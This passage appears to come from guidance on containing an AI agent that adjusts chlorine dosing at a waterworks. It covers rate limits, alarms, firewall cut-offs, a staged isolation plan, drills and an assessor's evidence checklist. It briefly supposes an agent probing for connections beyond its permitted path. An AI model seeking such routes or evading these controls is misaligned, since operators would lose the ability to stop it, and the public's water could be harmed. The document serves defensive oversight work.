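When both checks must agree, more than a third of the alarms are real, but the pair catches only 56% of harmful requests instead of 80%. The waterworks can have a technician investigate when one check raises an alarm, and close the return path automatically when both do. These figures depend heavily on the checks being independent. If both use the same flow sensor, one fault can trigger them together, and false closures could approach 36 a year.

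### Human response times and the speed of agents

Suppose an operator takes 5 minutes to notice an alarm and 10 to understand it, and the on-call engineer needs another 45 to arrive. In that hour, the broker's limits allow the agent to make five chlorine changes, totalling 0.5 milligrams per litre. Without a rate limit, an agent sending one request per second could send 3,600 requests.

The owner should base the agent's rate limit on a measured response time. If a night drill shows that help takes two hours, the agent could cross its whole range from 0.8 to 1.5 before anyone arrives. The owner then has to accept that outcome, slow the agent down, or let the operator on shift disconnect the agent without waiting for the engineer.

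A rate limit applies only to the permitted path, so it doesn't slow an agent that is looking for another one. One laboratory attack reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. People can't reliably interrupt an attack that fast, so the firewall should disconnect the zone after a single forbidden connection attempt. A false alarm does little harm at the waterworks because dosing continues. At a plant where losing the agent would disturb the process, the owner should first fix that dependence.

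After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommended live monitoring and mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. Some harm happens too fast for even automatic monitoring to stop it. If 80 grid batteries reverse within a second, an alarm arrives too late, and only the size of the zone limits the damage.

### The isolation plan

The January principles call for a tested isolation plan as part of the owner's business continuity plan. In July, the directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) published more detailed guidance with CISA and other agencies. The guidance describes a fictitious electricity transmission company that isolates its vital systems in five steps. The company cuts remote workers' access to the control network, then remote access from its own offices, then all links between office and plant. It next cuts less important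 links between control networks, and finally isolates the vital systems completely.

An owner can put the agent at the start of such a sequence. The plan would have these steps:

1. *Decide who may cut each connection.* The principles require a senior risk owner for each new connection but don't say who disconnects it. The person on shift needs that authority for the agent, because calling a manager at night takes time. The table below gives one possible division.
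2. *Set the triggers in advance.* Three refused requests in an hour might close the agent's return path, while an intruder in the office network might justify cutting every link to the office.
3. *List what must keep flowing.* The waterworks may have to send its chlorine readings to a regional control centre, which it can still do through its data diode. The July guidance also tells owners to identify critical customers, such as a hospital, and the service they need.
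4. *Remove hidden dependencies.* The plant may get its logins, clock signals or certificates from the office. If so, operators could find themselves locked out of their own screens soon after the cut.
5. *Make the cut and check that it holds.* ASD's ACSC recommends inspecting routing tables and running regular tests from both sides. The boundary test program can help by sending a normally permitted request, which should now fail.
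6. *Keep operating.* ASD's ACSC's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. A fixed chlorine setpoint of 1.2 may be adequate in September and far too low for the colder water of December. The plan therefore needs setpoints and flow limits for each season.
7. *Readmit the agent in stages.* Staff find the cause, restore an approved version, review or erase the memory, replace the credentials and repeat the boundary tests. The agent then returns as an adviser, later proposes changes, and writes setpoints again only after the risk owner agrees.

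| Connection to cut | Who may cut it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's return path | Any operator on shift, or the broker | Dosing at the fallback setpoint, measurements and the agent's advice |
| All the agent's connections | Any operator on shift, or the firewall | Everything except the agent |
| Vendors' remote access | On-call engineer | Local maintenance, with vendors visiting the site |
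| All links to the office | Plant manager, or the on-call engineer if the manager doesn't answer within 10 minutes | Plant control and outgoing data through the diode |
| Links between the plant's sites | Plant manager | Each site operates alone |

A plant with a flat network, in which every device can reach every other, can't use most of this table. Its only choice may be to disconnect the whole site, which makes staff more reluctant to act on an uncertain alarm.

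Neither the principles nor the July guidance sets an interval for drills. Closing the agent's return path takes minutes and shouldn't affect the water, so the waterworks could do it once a month, with shifts taking turns. A full isolation needs more preparation, so the waterworks might do it once a year. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating all vital systems together in such tests, because testing one system alone may miss a dependency. Staff also need a printed copy of the plan, since they may not be able to reach the electronic one during an isolation.

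During a long isolation, systems miss security patches, and staff may carry files in on USB drives, which can also bring in malware. Before reconnecting, staff should install the missing patches and scan the drives with an up-to-date tool. If they readmit the agent first, it may be running on a network where the other software is out of date.

### What an assessor should ask for

Written procedures are enough for maturity level 2, the second of four ratings for how well an organisation carries out its security processes. Level 3 requires evidence that staff follow those procedures, and certification requires both the procedures and the evidence. An assessor should therefore ask for records of real events as well as the written procedures.

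| Evidence to request | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| A list of everything the agent can change, with the worst result of each combination | The list gives the agent's intended tasks but not its permissions |
| Current records of each zone and conduit, including data flows, access points and target levels | The latest record is older than the agent |
| Boundary tests with refused as well as accepted requests | The report describes only successful runs by the agent |
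| Measured effects on the process, compared with the calculated worst case | Every test has a tick beside it but no measurements |
| Tests of the achieved level at the plant | The owner offers only product certificates |
| Proof that protection and fallback control work without the agent | Nobody has switched the agent off during normal operation |
| Approved versions of the model, instructions, memory and tools | Staff can't say which model is running today |
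| Change forms for plant equipment that the agent can affect | The forms don't mention agents |
| The full record of one request, chosen by the assessor | The request appears under an operator's name, or its inputs are gone |
| Alarm history, with the reason for closing each alarm | There were no alarms all year, or staff closed hundreds within seconds |
| Drill records with measured response times | The plan says "immediately", but nobody has timed it |
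| The decision to readmit the agent after its last disconnection | Staff restarted it without finding the cause |

If time is short, the assessor can ask the operator on shift to close the agent's return path during normal operation, once the owner has approved the test. The operator should know how to do this without calling anyone, the PLC should change to its fallback setpoint, and the log should show who closed the path and when. If the operator is afraid to try, the plant probably depends on the agent more than its drawings show.
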